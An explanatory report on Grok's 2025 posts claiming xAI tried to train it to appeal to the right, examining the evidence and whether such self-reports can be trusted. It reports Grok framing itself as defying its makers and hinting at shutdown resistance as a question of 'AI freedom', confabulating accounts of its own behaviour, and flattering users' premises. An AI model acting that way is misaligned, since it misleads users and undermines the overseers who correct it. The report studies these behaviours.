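# Grok's 2025 claims that xAI tried to train it to appeal to the right

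## What Grok said on X in March and May 2025

Grok is a chatbot launched in 2023 by xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, which sources from 2026 call SpaceXAI. Since March 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, have been able to get a public reply from Grok by tagging @grok in a post. In several replies that spring, Grok wrote that xAI had tried to change its answers to suit Musk or the political right, but that it kept to the facts regardless.

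Grok made the best known of these claims on 1 May 2025. The user @ChaosAgent_42 told Grok that "the smarter you get, the less MAGA likes your answers", and asked why. MAGA, short for Donald Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again", here means his supporters. The question assumed that Grok was getting smarter and that Trump's supporters liked it less as a result, and Grok accepted both assumptions. It replied that its answers aimed for "facts and nuance", which could clash with what some of those supporters expected, and that it often gave "neutral takes, like affirming trans rights or debunking vaccine myths". It then wrote that "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right", and that its "focus on truth over ideology" could frustrate anyone who wanted full agreement. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Has a Problem* printed the whole exchange the next day.

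The posts were real and widely seen. Within a day, the question had over 4 million views and 50,000 likes, and the reply had over 1.8 million views and 36,000 likes, according to *Woke Grok AI* (2025), an entry in the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme. One user quoted the sentence about appealing to the right, added laughter, and got over 150,000 likes, about four times as many as the reply. Many people must have seen the sentence without the rest of the reply. Grok's posts rarely get this much attention. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild*, sampled 41,735 interactions with @grok between August and November 2025 and found that half of Grok's replies had 20 views or fewer after two days.

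When other users pressed Grok on what it had written, it repeated the claim more strongly in one answer, writing "I know xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right". It said the effort was "likely driven by" Musk's complaints about liberal bias in AI and by demand from conservative users. Tangermann's *MAGA Angry as Elon Musk's Grok AI Keeps Explaining Why Their Beliefs* quoted more of this reply, in which Grok added "I don't 'resist' training", attributed its accuracy to its design, and cited a 2025 Washington Post article in support.

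A user then asked whether Grok was admitting that Musk and his team were purposely making it a "conservative propagandist". Fox 5 New York's *AI bot Grok suggests facts ‘clash with some MAGA expectations’* (2025) reported that Grok said no, writing that xAI "aims for neutrality, not conservative propaganda" and that the evidence showed efforts to reduce bias. When a user pointed out that this conflicted with its original sentence, Grok stood by the sentence but reinterpreted it. It agreed that it had written that xAI tried to make it appeal to the right, "but that's part of their push for neutrality", and said xAI wanted it to be less "woke" and more truth-seeking. As proof that it was not a propagandist, Grok added that its answers "often lean left on issues like transgender rights or economics".

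Grok never withdrew the original sentence. In every version, Grok said that xAI tried to move its answers away from the left and that it put facts first. "Appeal to the right" and "neutrality" need not contradict each other, since a company that thinks its model leans left may well describe a push rightward as a push to the center, and its critics may describe the same push as pandering. But Grok's account of where it started also changed. Affirming trans rights is an example of a neutral take in the first reply, while transgender rights is an example of a subject on which Grok leans left in the last. If the first reply is right, a push for neutrality had nothing to correct on that subject.

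The replies also conflict over whether Grok resisted the training. The first contrasts xAI's attempt with Grok's "focus on truth", suggesting that the two conflicted, but in a later one Grok denies resisting. Grok's confidence also varies. It "knows" that the attempt took place, calls the motive "likely", and writes that balance "seems" to be the goal. None of these replies gives a date, a method or an instruction. The details Grok does give about its own history can be flimsy. In the same thread, it traced its creation "partly" to a 2023 incident in which ChatGPT refused to use a racial slur in a hypothetical case. Tyla (2025) looked for the source of this claim and found a one-word post by Musk ("Concerning.") about the refusal.

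### The earlier replies about Musk

Five weeks earlier, on 26 March 2025, Grok had made a similar statement about Musk himself. At the time, users were asking @grok to review their accounts and say which politician or writer they sounded like. In one of these threads, the conversation turned to posts in which Grok had called Musk the top spreader of misinformation on X. One user said they had assumed these posts were fake because they did not think Musk would let his own chatbot make him look bad.

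The comment did not ask Grok anything, and Mediaite's *Grok Reveals Elon Musk Has ‘Tried Tweaking My Responses’* noted that only a post further up the thread had tagged the account. Grok still replied, in the third person. It wrote that it had given Musk that label because his 200 million followers amplified false claims, and that "Despite xAI's attempts to tweak responses, Grok's stance persists". Another user then warned Grok to be careful, since Musk owned it and might turn it off. Grok agreed that Musk probably had control over it. xAI "has tried tweaking my responses to avoid this", it wrote, "but I stick to the evidence". It added that turning it off would "spark a big debate on AI freedom vs. corporate power". International Business Times UK's *AI Chatbot Grok Just Labelled Elon Musk A 'Top Misinformation Spreader'* embedded the user's comment and Grok's second reply, both dated 26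 March.

These replies differ from the May ones in the kind of change they describe, as well as in subject. "Tweaking" responses can mean just editing the instructions that a chatbot reads, as had happened shortly before. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that an unapproved change to Grok's instructions in February had briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Trump spread misinformation. "Training" a model is a different and much larger operation. Few readers in May treated the difference as important.

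### How users and the press took the posts

Many people took Grok's claims as a confession. Mediaite's headline used the word "reveal" for Grok's claim about the tweaking. In May a user on X asked "did the bot just admit" that Musk had trained it to lie for conservatives and had failed, though Grok had written nothing about lying. BroBible's *‘It’s Turning Into Ultron’* also treated the reply as exposing a bias in Grok's programming.

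Gizmodo and Tangermann presented the story as a failure by Musk, who had wanted an "anti-woke" chatbot but got one that kept contradicting his political allies about tariffs, vaccines and the price of gasoline. This reading rests mostly on what Grok wrote about those subjects, which anyone could check, and would be fairly well supported without the remark about training. But Tangermann also included the "tweaking" reply from March in the May story without dating it, which made two exchanges on different matters look like one dispute between Grok and its maker.

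The most popular interpretation was that Grok had rebelled. Business Today's *'I’ve labelled him a top misinformation spreader'* (2025) described a "digital rebellion" after the March replies. In May, a user's post claiming that an AI was, for the first time, "actively and knowingly rebelling against its programmers wishes" got over 39,000 likes. Others jokingly compared Grok to Ultron, the Marvel robot that turns on its creators, and one of these jokes passed 5 million views. Grok's statement that it was not resisting training did not change this interpretation. Tangermann quoted the statement but later in the same article described the chatbot as practically at war with its creator. It may be relevant that the company markets Grok as rebellious, since X's help page describes it as an assistant with "a rebellious streak".

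In March, one journalist, Al-Sibai, tried to reproduce Grok's defiance of Musk for *Grok Is Rebelling Against Elon Musk, Daring Him to Shut It Down*. Grok at first seemed to dodge a similar question. When Al-Sibai used wording closer to the original, Grok answered that it did not "criticize" anyone, and that if Musk wanted to pull the plug, "that's his call". A single informal trial cannot settle much, but a fixed attitude toward Musk should have held up better when the wording changed. Tyla was among the few outlets to warn readers that chatbots regularly make untrue statements.

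Fox 5 New York noted on 2 May that Musk did not appear to have responded to the posts of 1 May, and Tyla asked his representatives for comment. No later answer from Musk or xAI has come to light. Musk did criticize other answers from Grok. When it defended its reliance on The Atlantic and the BBC in another exchange that month, he replied "This is embarrassing", as Futurism reported; International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI or Responsible Chatbot?* places that exchange around 10 May. In June, after Grok wrote that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, Musk called the answer a "major fail" and added "Working on it", according to The Independent's *Elon Musk calls Grok answer a ‘major fail’*. His silence about the May claim is hard to interpret as either confirmation or denial, because Grok answers millions of posts and he would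 probably leave most of its answers alone, including some false ones.

### How an @grok reply comes about

The posts' value as testimony depends on how Grok produces them. The account runs on a language model, a program that continues a text. The model's behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which xAI sets in stages.

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. xAI (2025) tells users of its app and website that Grok was pretrained mainly on public material from the internet, and that the finished model does not "reference or access" this material. The material influences Grok's answers only through its effect on the model's weights.

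Fine-tuning comes afterwards and shapes how the model answers. 404 Media describes two ways of doing it. Programmers can write new examples of good output and train the model on those, or they can give the model's answers numerical scores so that it learns to produce answers that score well. If xAI tried to train Grok, in the strict sense of the word, to appeal to the right, it most likely did so at this stage.

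A developer can also steer a model without training it or changing its weights, by editing its system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before the user's message. In a mid-May 2025 statement reproduced by Neowin, xAI described an unauthorized change to the instructions of the "Grok response bot" on X, so the @grok account clearly has its own system prompt.

The system prompt is only part of the context, which is all the text available to the model when it answers. The context also includes the post that calls on Grok, earlier posts in the thread and any search results. According to X's help page, Grok can choose whether to search public posts and the web. Both the thread and the searches can strongly affect its answers. In July 2025, after a scandal over antisemitic posts, xAI published an explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied on his blog. The prompt then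 in use included an instruction to reply "just like a human", and xAI found that this and similar lines had made Grok reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in the same thread. In another post, Willison (2025) recorded xAI's account of how Grok 4, a later model than the one that answered in May, responded when asked for its surname. It had none, so it searched the internet and came back with a joke that was circulating about it.

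From the context the model then generates its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For every token it knows, it computes the probability that this one comes next. The program picks one, usually with some element of chance, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If c is the context and w₁, w₂, … wₙ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

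P(w₁ … wₙ | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

Each factor depends on the weights, the context and the words already chosen. Once the model has written "xAI tried to train me to", it has to continue with something that fits. The procedure doesn't compare the sentence with a record of what xAI did unless the context contains one.

A self-report is a statement a model makes about itself, including its training, motives or inner workings. "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right" is a self-report, and so is "I stick to the evidence". Some self-reports are confabulations, which are fluent accounts given without knowledge of the facts and without intent to deceive. Grok gave a likely example in late February 2025, described in TheWrap's *Grok Walks Back Talk That Elon Musk Is No. 1 Misinformation Spreader*. On a Sunday, Grok named Musk, in two words, as the biggest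 spreader of disinformation on X. On Monday it gave six paragraphs of hedging instead. When TheWrap pointed out the change, Grok explained that its perspective "evolves as I process new information" and that it had "recalibrated". It added that the day before it might have leaned toward "state actors or a different individual", when in fact it had answered "Elon Musk".

That explanation was wrong about a documented fact. But a confabulation can be correct, as a guess can, so Grok's statement about xAI could be true even if Grok had no way of knowing it.

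## The case that Grok told the truth about xAI

Grok's reply of 1 May 2025 contains two claims that need separate evidence: that xAI tried to move Grok's answers to the right, and that Grok kept to the truth regardless. The public record supports the first claim well, even without Grok's statement, but the evidence for the second is much weaker. Only what xAI did before 1 May can make the first claim true, though its later conduct can at most make an earlier attempt more believable.

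### xAI's efforts before May 2025

Musk publicly promised such a change within weeks of Grok's launch. xAI opened Grok to paying subscribers of X on 8 December 2023, and conservatives soon complained about its answers. According to a Washington Post article reprinted by the Press Herald, Grok had replied "yes" when a user asked whether trans women are real women, had called the link between vaccines and autism a debunked myth, and had endorsed diversity programs. The psychologist Jordan Peterson found Grok nearly as "woke" as ChatGPT. He blamed the academic texts that such models learn from and trusted Musk not to make things worse, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s anti-woke chatbot "Grok" is too woke for its audience*. Musk answered that the internet was "overrun with woke nonsense" and that Grok would improve.

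In the same month David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand who studies political bias in AI, gave Grok several political orientation tests. Its results were broadly similar to ChatGPT's. Marginal Revolution's *What is the political orientation of GROK?* (2023) quoted Rozado's conclusion that Grok's answers to political questions "tend to often be left of center". Rozado's larger study of 24 models on eleven tests gave the same result for Grok, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s chatbot Grok leans much further to the left*.

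Musk objected that one of Rozado's charts "exaggerates the situation", and Rozado agreed that it put Grok further left than some of his other tests did. But Musk also wrote that "we are taking immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral". If Grok was left of center, that meant moving it to the right. Musk's statement is the best single piece of evidence for Grok's claim because it comes from the head of the company, gives a direction, and predates the claim by about seventeen months. He didn't say how the shift would be made, and neither he nor X answered when The Washington Post asked what they were doing to alter Grok's politics.

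In early 2025, Business Insider reported on the people xAI employs to review Grok's answers. xAI instructed them to challenge Grok on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics, according to the summary in Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) likewise described programmers working under Musk's direction to rid Grok's replies of "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Companies normally use reviewers' judgments for fine-tuning, so the instructions to reviewers are evidence of training, the word Grok used, in its strict sense. Nothing else on record from before May is as specific about training, since the February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump changed only the system prompt.

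There are also signs that Grok had moved toward the center by then. Rozado's *New results of state of the art LLMs* reports the results of four political orientation tests on a newer set of models, including Grok 3, which came out in February 2025. The models as a group still lean left, but Grok 3 is closer to the center on average. Grok 3 was still in service when Grok made its claims, since Musk didn't replace it with Grok 4 until July. A deliberate push would explain the result, but so might a different mix of training documents chosen for other reasons.

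### What xAI did next

On 21 June 2025, seven weeks after Grok's reply, Musk asked users of X for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training Grok. This request about training was public, so nobody had to rely on Grok or an anonymous employee to learn of it. Czopek found several plainly false claims among the responses, such as that secondhand smoke is not real and that Michelle Obama is a man. Earlier on 21 June, when a user asked what its next version would change, Grok had said that xAI would probably reduce content that people saw as "overly progressive".

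Changes to Grok's system prompt are easier to follow because xAI began publishing its prompts after an unauthorized edit in mid-May. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Users soon noticed a difference. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a reply in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. xAI removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims after Grok's antisemitic posts that week, but restored it on 15 July.

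The New York Times tried to measure the effect of these edits. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters used Grok's API, the interface for programmers, to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions under system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. As long as the model itself stayed the same, a consistent difference between the answers had to come from the prompts.

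Under the prompt of 11 July, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved left, according to the passage of the Times article that FlowingData quoted, and most of these concerned social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The count alone is not overwhelming evidence of a shift to the right. The narrowest split these descriptions allow is about 21 answers moving right and 14 moving left, and 35 coin tosses would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten.

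Individual answers are more persuasive evidence, because some changed in the way Musk had asked for. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June, Grok blamed the right, and Musk promised a fix. When the Times repeated the question under the prompt of 6 July, Grok answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents".

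This is good evidence that xAI steered Grok to the right in the summer of 2025. But the Times tested prompts, while Grok's claim was about training, and the earliest prompt in The Decoder's account dates from two weeks after Grok's reply. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* attributes the shift mostly to fine-tuning, but its own example suggests a prompt change. When Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization, Musk apologized for an "idiotic response" and promised a fix by morning. The next day, Grok named low fertility instead. A company can edit a prompt in a minute, but retraining and checking a large model overnight would be unusually fast.

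### Where Grok stands in 2026

Later measurements place Grok anywhere from the left to the center-right. In late 2025, Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, asking each question three times and using Rozado's wording to allow comparison with his results. On the 62-question Political Compass test, Grok was the only mainstream chatbot that had shifted noticeably to the right. On a shorter Pew Research Center quiz, it was classified as an "establishment liberal".

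Ordinary readers saw little sign of a move to the right. Stanford GSB reported that researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth put 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. One of the researchers wrote in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that these readers judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. Conservative activists at MRC Free Speech America (2025), which campaigns against what it sees as liberal bias in technology, were still unhappy that November, complaining that Grok had recommended Democrats in all six races it was asked about, including Zohran Mamdani for mayor of New York.

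In 2026, Musk and X promoted a new version, Grok 4.20, as the least "politically correct" chatbot, and users shared its "non woke" answers alongside competitors' answers, according to Fox News. Tests from that year found more right-leaning answers from Grok. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Grok's biased answers leaned mostly right, while those from the other three leaned left, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

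The Washington Post's test of June 2026 is especially useful because it took its questions from the Stanford and Dartmouth study. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, asked each model for answers of at most 30 words and sorted them by hand by whether they argued for the left, the right or both. Grok argued only for the left in 40 percent of its answers, only for the right in 33 percent and for both in 27 percent, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. With 30 questions, that would be 12, 10 and 8 answers, so the finding that Grok still leaned left rests on a difference of about two answers. No other model in the test gave as many right-leaning answers. Compared with how readers judged Grok a year earlier, this looks like a large move to the right, although the Post used much shorter answers and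 a single reporter scored them.

The most lopsided result came in October 2026 from Convovo, a research team working with Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. The team asked Grok 4.7 which candidate to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor, three times per race, with web search on and instructions not to hedge. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) calculates from the published data that Grok chose the Republican in 952 of the 1,038 answers that named a major-party candidate, or 92 percent. Grok refused 375 times, so Republican picks made up about two thirds of all 1,437 answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97 percent of its major-party picks. Both companies' consumer apps refused the same question.

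Without web access, Grok's preference for Republicans disappeared. In a trial with 30 races, it refused 27 times and picked a Democrat in the other three, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). In a follow-up on all 479 races, which also gave it the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times it was asked in 441 of them. Parikh concluded that GPT's choice came largely from its weights, while Grok's depended on what it searched for and found. With search on, 39 percent of Grok's answers cited a conservative Christian voter guide and 23 percent cited the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group.

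This result is ambiguous evidence for Grok's claim about training. A refusal does not show which candidate a model would favor, and fine-tuning can influence which sources a model searches for and relies on. Each request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens of extra text that the researchers could not read or remove. If that text contained instructions about sources, xAI could have produced the whole effect without any political training.

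### "Politically neutral" or "appeal to the right"

xAI says that it wants neutrality, and in December 2023 this was a fair description of the direction it needed to take. A company that wanted its left-leaning model in the middle would have pushed it right, and so would a company that wanted to please conservatives. Outsiders could have told the two aims apart only later, by watching whether the push stopped at the center and what it did to answers that were already accurate.

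Grok's answers did average out near the center, and Mediaite described Grok and Google's Gemini as by far the most balanced models in the Post's test. But Gemini gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers, while Grok did so in only 27 percent and argued for one side or the other in the rest.

Grok has changed sides on transgender issues. Its plain "yes" about trans women dates from 2023, and in May 2025 it still listed affirming trans rights among its neutral takes. On 8 July it wrote that the number of genders was "potentially infinite", but by 11 July it said there were only two. In the Post's test a year later, it argued only for the right on trans rights. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* pointed out that this is also Musk's position. A push for neutrality should have stopped before Grok argued for only one side.

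Musk's objection to Grok's answer about political violence is also hard to explain as an attempt to correct bias. He said Grok was "parroting legacy media", but several studies support its statement that right-wing violence in the United States has been deadlier. A company aiming for neutrality would have had no reason to remove that answer unless it had better data.

xAI can fairly reply that its published instructions name no party and that distrust of the media could apply to conservative outlets too. It can also dispute the baseline. The version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, without the instructions used on X, gave the Times answers that The Decoder calls much more neutral and similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. But in the Post's test a year later, the model behind ChatGPT argued only for the left 80 percent of the time. If ChatGPT was already like that in 2025, matching it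 was a poor sign of neutrality. Brookings notes that no definition of political neutrality has wide acceptance, and many critics doubt that it is possible at all.

For the period before May 2025, the evidence supports Grok's claim that xAI tried to move it to the right, but not the motive Grok gave. "Appeal" suggests that xAI wanted to win over an audience, and nothing public from those months describes such a plan. The edits of that summer mostly followed Musk's complaints, so a wish to satisfy Musk explains them at least as well as a wish to satisfy conservatives in general. The argument continued in December 2026, when Vice President JD Vance warned that the people who build AI would push their politics into every answer. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, responded that Musk was the one who had been "caught doing it".

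### Whether Grok kept to the truth

Grok's second claim is true only if its answers were accurate and their accuracy is why they persisted despite xAI's efforts. There are three common explanations for why Grok kept giving answers that conservatives disliked, and only one involves accuracy.

Under that explanation, Grok followed expert opinion, which on many disputed subjects is closer to what American liberals believe. This works well for vaccines and autism, where the research is clear, but less well for a reply that Al-Sibai describes in *Wake Up Sheeple*. When a user asked for the worst president ever, Grok cited Trump's score of 10.92 out of 100 in a ranking based on scholars' opinions. Grok reported the score correctly, but the ranking is a set of judgments, and a conservative may reasonably distrust the scholars who made them. On questions such as whether abortion should be legal,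 experts can supply facts but cannot settle the answer. Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher who worked on the study of perceived slant, told the Post that most political questions require people to add their values to the facts.

Musk says Grok copied an internet that leans left. Brookings offers some support, noting that AI companies draw heavily on Reddit, whose users lean left, and on Wikipedia, which Musk accuses of the same bias. The leanings of other chatbots are also consistent with his explanation. But text that leans left can still be right about vaccines, so his explanation does not show that any particular answer was wrong.

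Rozado told the Post in 2023 that Grok and ChatGPT had probably learned from similar online text, so it was not very surprising that they gave similar answers. The Decoder adds that xAI may also have trained Grok on the output of other chatbots. Fine-tuning may contribute too. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) cites researchers who think that training models to be "kind and fair" moves them to the left.

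These explanations can all be true at once. Online text contains a lot of both expert and political opinion, and a model trained on it will pick up both. Rozado's explanation has the best support because it also accounts for why chatbots from rival companies resemble each other. It does not require Grok to have resisted anyone. Pretraining on an enormous amount of text gives a model many habits, and a modest amount of later training or a few lines of instructions will change some of them and leave others unchanged.

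Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, shows the same thing without any claim that it rebelled. Gab says it built Arya on "conservative principles", and Brookings found it at the far right end of Pew's scale. In the Post's test, which asked for short written answers instead of multiple-choice ones, half of Arya's answers argued only for the left.

If Grok had held to the truth against xAI's wishes, new instructions should have made little difference to its factual answers. Two weeks after its reply of 1 May, an employee's unauthorized edit made it bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball. By July, a few new lines in the prompt had reversed its answer on political violence. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told the Times that Grok is "not that easy to control", and the answers that moved left that summer support his view. Its answers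 on social issues such as abortion moved left under a prompt that told it to be more independent and to distrust the mainstream media. Truthfulness would not explain that shift, but an unforeseen side effect of the instructions would.

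## The case that Grok was giving a plausible answer without knowing

xAI probably did try to move Grok to the right before May 2025, but Grok could have written so without knowing anything about its own training. The material for its reply of 1 May was available in the question, in the news and probably in its instructions. A model that continues text in a likely way could have combined these into much the same answer.

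### What went into the reply

@ChaosAgent_42's question already contained its premises, so the easiest answer was one that flattered Grok and blamed Trump's supporters. Grok tended to go along with its users. In July 2025 Musk wrote that it had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please", according to CBS News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot on X, posts antisemitic comments, later deleted*. Musk had an interest in blaming users for the antisemitic posts, but Grok's explanations did vary with the wording of the question. When another user wrote that "MAGA is having a really hard time accepting your posts", Grok blamed its "diverse training data" and its critics' confirmation bias. The parts of that reply that Tangermann quotes don't mention xAI trying to change Grok.

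But the question of 1 May did not mention xAI or training, so its wording cannot explain the whole reply. The instructions for the @grok account may explain some of the rest. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025), published on a Chinese developer site, reprints the system prompt that xAI released on 16 May. The prompt describes the second step of a two-step process, in which Grok receives the user's question with an analysis of the post and turns the analysis into a reply of up to 750 characters. It includes the line "You stick strongly to only your core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality."

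Grok's descriptions of itself closely resemble that line. In March it wrote "I stick to the evidence", and on 1 May it wrote of its "focus on truth over ideology" and its "neutral takes". A model with that line in its context could produce these phrases just by paraphrasing xAI's instructions, though readers took them as signs of resistance to xAI.

Grok's prompt may have been different on 1 May. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI restored the previous version of the prompt after an unauthorized edit on 14 May. The published text therefore probably resembles the one in use on 13 May, almost two weeks after the reply. phrawzty (2025), in *Grok (x.ai) prompt [2025-04-27]*, saved a Grok prompt from four days before the reply, but it belongs to the chat assistant in xAI's apps, not to the @grok account, and has no line about truth-seeking.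 It also lacks a warning about Grok 3.5 that appears in the 16 May version, so xAI seems to have revised at least that prompt in between.

Even the published file may be incomplete. Willison noted in *14 posts tagged “grok”* that the prompts xAI had published did not include a line it blamed for the antisemitic posts of July. The "core beliefs" line therefore probably contributed to the reply, but this is not proven. The prompt of 1 May might also have contained an instruction to please conservatives, which Grok could have read. But nobody has reported such an instruction, and Grok wrote that xAI had tried to "train" it. Two weeks later, when its prompt did contain an instruction, it wrote "I'm instructed".

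Grok could have gotten the claim about xAI from web searches. The published prompt tells Grok to treat the analysis it receives as "a first-pass internet search" whose results "are NOT your beliefs". Grok then writes the final reply in its own voice, so a reader cannot tell which parts came from a search. One of the March replies reads like a summary of news coverage. It referred to Grok in the third person and mentioned a "debate on AI independence vs. bias".

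Grok could have found plenty of coverage of its disagreements with Musk. Goddard (2025), in *Musk’s AI Says He’s Not Telling the Truth*, quoted a Washington Post article on 21 March that said Grok was "often at odds with Musk himself". According to The Independent's *Musk claimed his AI chatbot Grok would be ‘truth-seeking.’*, which summarized the Post's report, Musk had complained that the "woke mind virus" still affected Grok 3 and was "tough to remove" because the internet had so much "woke content". The report also said that developers often shape a model's answers after its initial training, and listed subjects on which Grok contradicted Musk, including immigration and the treatment of trans youth. Anyone who had read it could have written that xAI tried to make Grok less "woke" and that Grok still contradicted Musk.

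Grok may well have drawn on this report. In its follow-up, it cited "a 2025 Washington Post article" as evidence that it often debunked ideological claims. If this was the March article, it came out about a month after Grok 3, so Grok probably found it through a search rather than learning it in pretraining. The citation shows that Grok was using press coverage to describe its own behavior, but it doesn't prove that Grok had no other source, since people also cite newspapers about themselves when they want to convince others.

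Grok's use of "likely" about the motives for the effort is a weaker clue. An outside commentator might hedge this way, but so might an engineer who had worked on the training and had to guess at the owner's motives. xAI also told Grok to express uncertainty when unsure, in the prompt published later that month.

### Hearsay and invention

If Grok got its claim from such articles, it was repeating hearsay about itself rather than inventing an answer. Hearsay is often true when the original writers were well informed, but it is only as reliable as they were.

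Probability shows why hearsay adds nothing to its sources. Let T be the hypothesis that xAI tried to move Grok to the right, W the public writing on the subject, and R Grok's reply. Suppose that, given this writing, Grok was equally likely to reply as it did whether or not xAI had tried:

P(R | T, W) = P(R | not T, W)

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

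P(T | R, W) = P(T | W).

The reply should therefore not change the confidence of someone who already knows the public writing. Treating it as further evidence would count Musk's statements twice.

The first equation could be false for two reasons. Training might leave traces in a model's weights that the model can report, which is a question for experiments on introspection. Or Grok might have had information in its context that the public lacked, as later events showed it did at least once in 2025.

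### Self-reports that can be checked

Grok's accounts were most accurate when the relevant fact was in its prompt. In February 2025, users found an instruction there to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". TheWrap reported that when TechCrunch asked Grok for its "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, Grok replied that it had explicit instructions not to mention either man. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the change to the prompt and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, as Nolan reported. Grok was right that there was an instruction, though it slightly misdescribed it, since the instruction concerned sources and not names. Grok only had to repeat text from its prompt to give this answer, which required no knowledge of its own workings.

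Grok did much worse on the Monday after users found the instruction, when TheWrap asked why it had stopped naming Musk as the biggest spreader of disinformation. This was when it claimed to have "recalibrated" and misdescribed its own answer of the day before. It apparently had no record of that answer to read. xAI had been editing the prompt over the weekend, which may have caused the change, but Grok attributed it to new information and refined reasoning. (Chatting with users does not alter a model's weights, so Grok could not have been revising its opinion overnight.)

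The February edit was public knowledge by March, so when Grok wrote in its replies that month that xAI "has tried tweaking my responses", it may only have been repeating the news. It also wrote that it stuck to the evidence regardless. But less than three weeks later, on 13 April, The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reported that Grok 2 and Grok 3 no longer named Musk or Trump as the biggest spreader of misinformation, even when the reporter rephrased the question.

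xAI said that the prompt had not changed, so The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other hidden control. If it was fine-tuning, this is additional evidence that xAI was training Grok on political subjects before May. But it also suggests that Grok could not report the results of such training, because on 1 May it was still writing as if it had held firm.

The best evidence that Grok could reveal something new comes from 14 May, when it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about other subjects. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) reported that when a user asked whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spread misinformation, Grok turned abruptly to South Africa and wrote that it was "instructed to accept white genocide as real" and to treat the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated. *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk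 Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* (Landymore) emphasized that Grok had volunteered this.

xAI did not comment until the next evening. It then wrote that an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Grok's account was detailed and came before xAI's admission, and it would have been an odd thing to write if no such instruction existed. So in this case the first equation fails, and the reply was real evidence. The statement of 1 May was much vaguer, and its content was already public.

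Grok's other explanations that week were less consistent. On the day of the incident, CNBC asked whether someone had programmed it to discuss the subject. Grok cited users' posts and news stories about its behavior, inferred "a deliberate adjustment in my programming or training data", and named Musk's influence as the likely source, according to CNBC's report, carried by NBC DFW as *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025). Grok was relying on hearsay and guesswork, even though the instruction may still have been in its prompt. By the next morning, it was telling CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas.

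In Fortune, Nolan and Smith (2025), *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, printed a long answer in which Grok wrote that its creators had "explicitly directed" it to accept the narrative, and that this "conflicted with my core design". In another answer, printed by The Present Age (2025), Grok denied receiving any such instruction and blamed "an over-weighted subset of training data". That answer linked to a Business Insider article, so Grok was probably drawing on the news again. xAI had probably removed the instruction by then, so Grok had no better source to read.

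xAI's admission contradicts both denials. It supports the confession to Fortune only in part, since Grok blamed its "creators" and xAI blamed an unauthorized change by someone it did not name. xAI also did not quote the instruction in its statement. Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the text, but Platformer warned readers not to trust chatbots on such matters, "Grok in particular".

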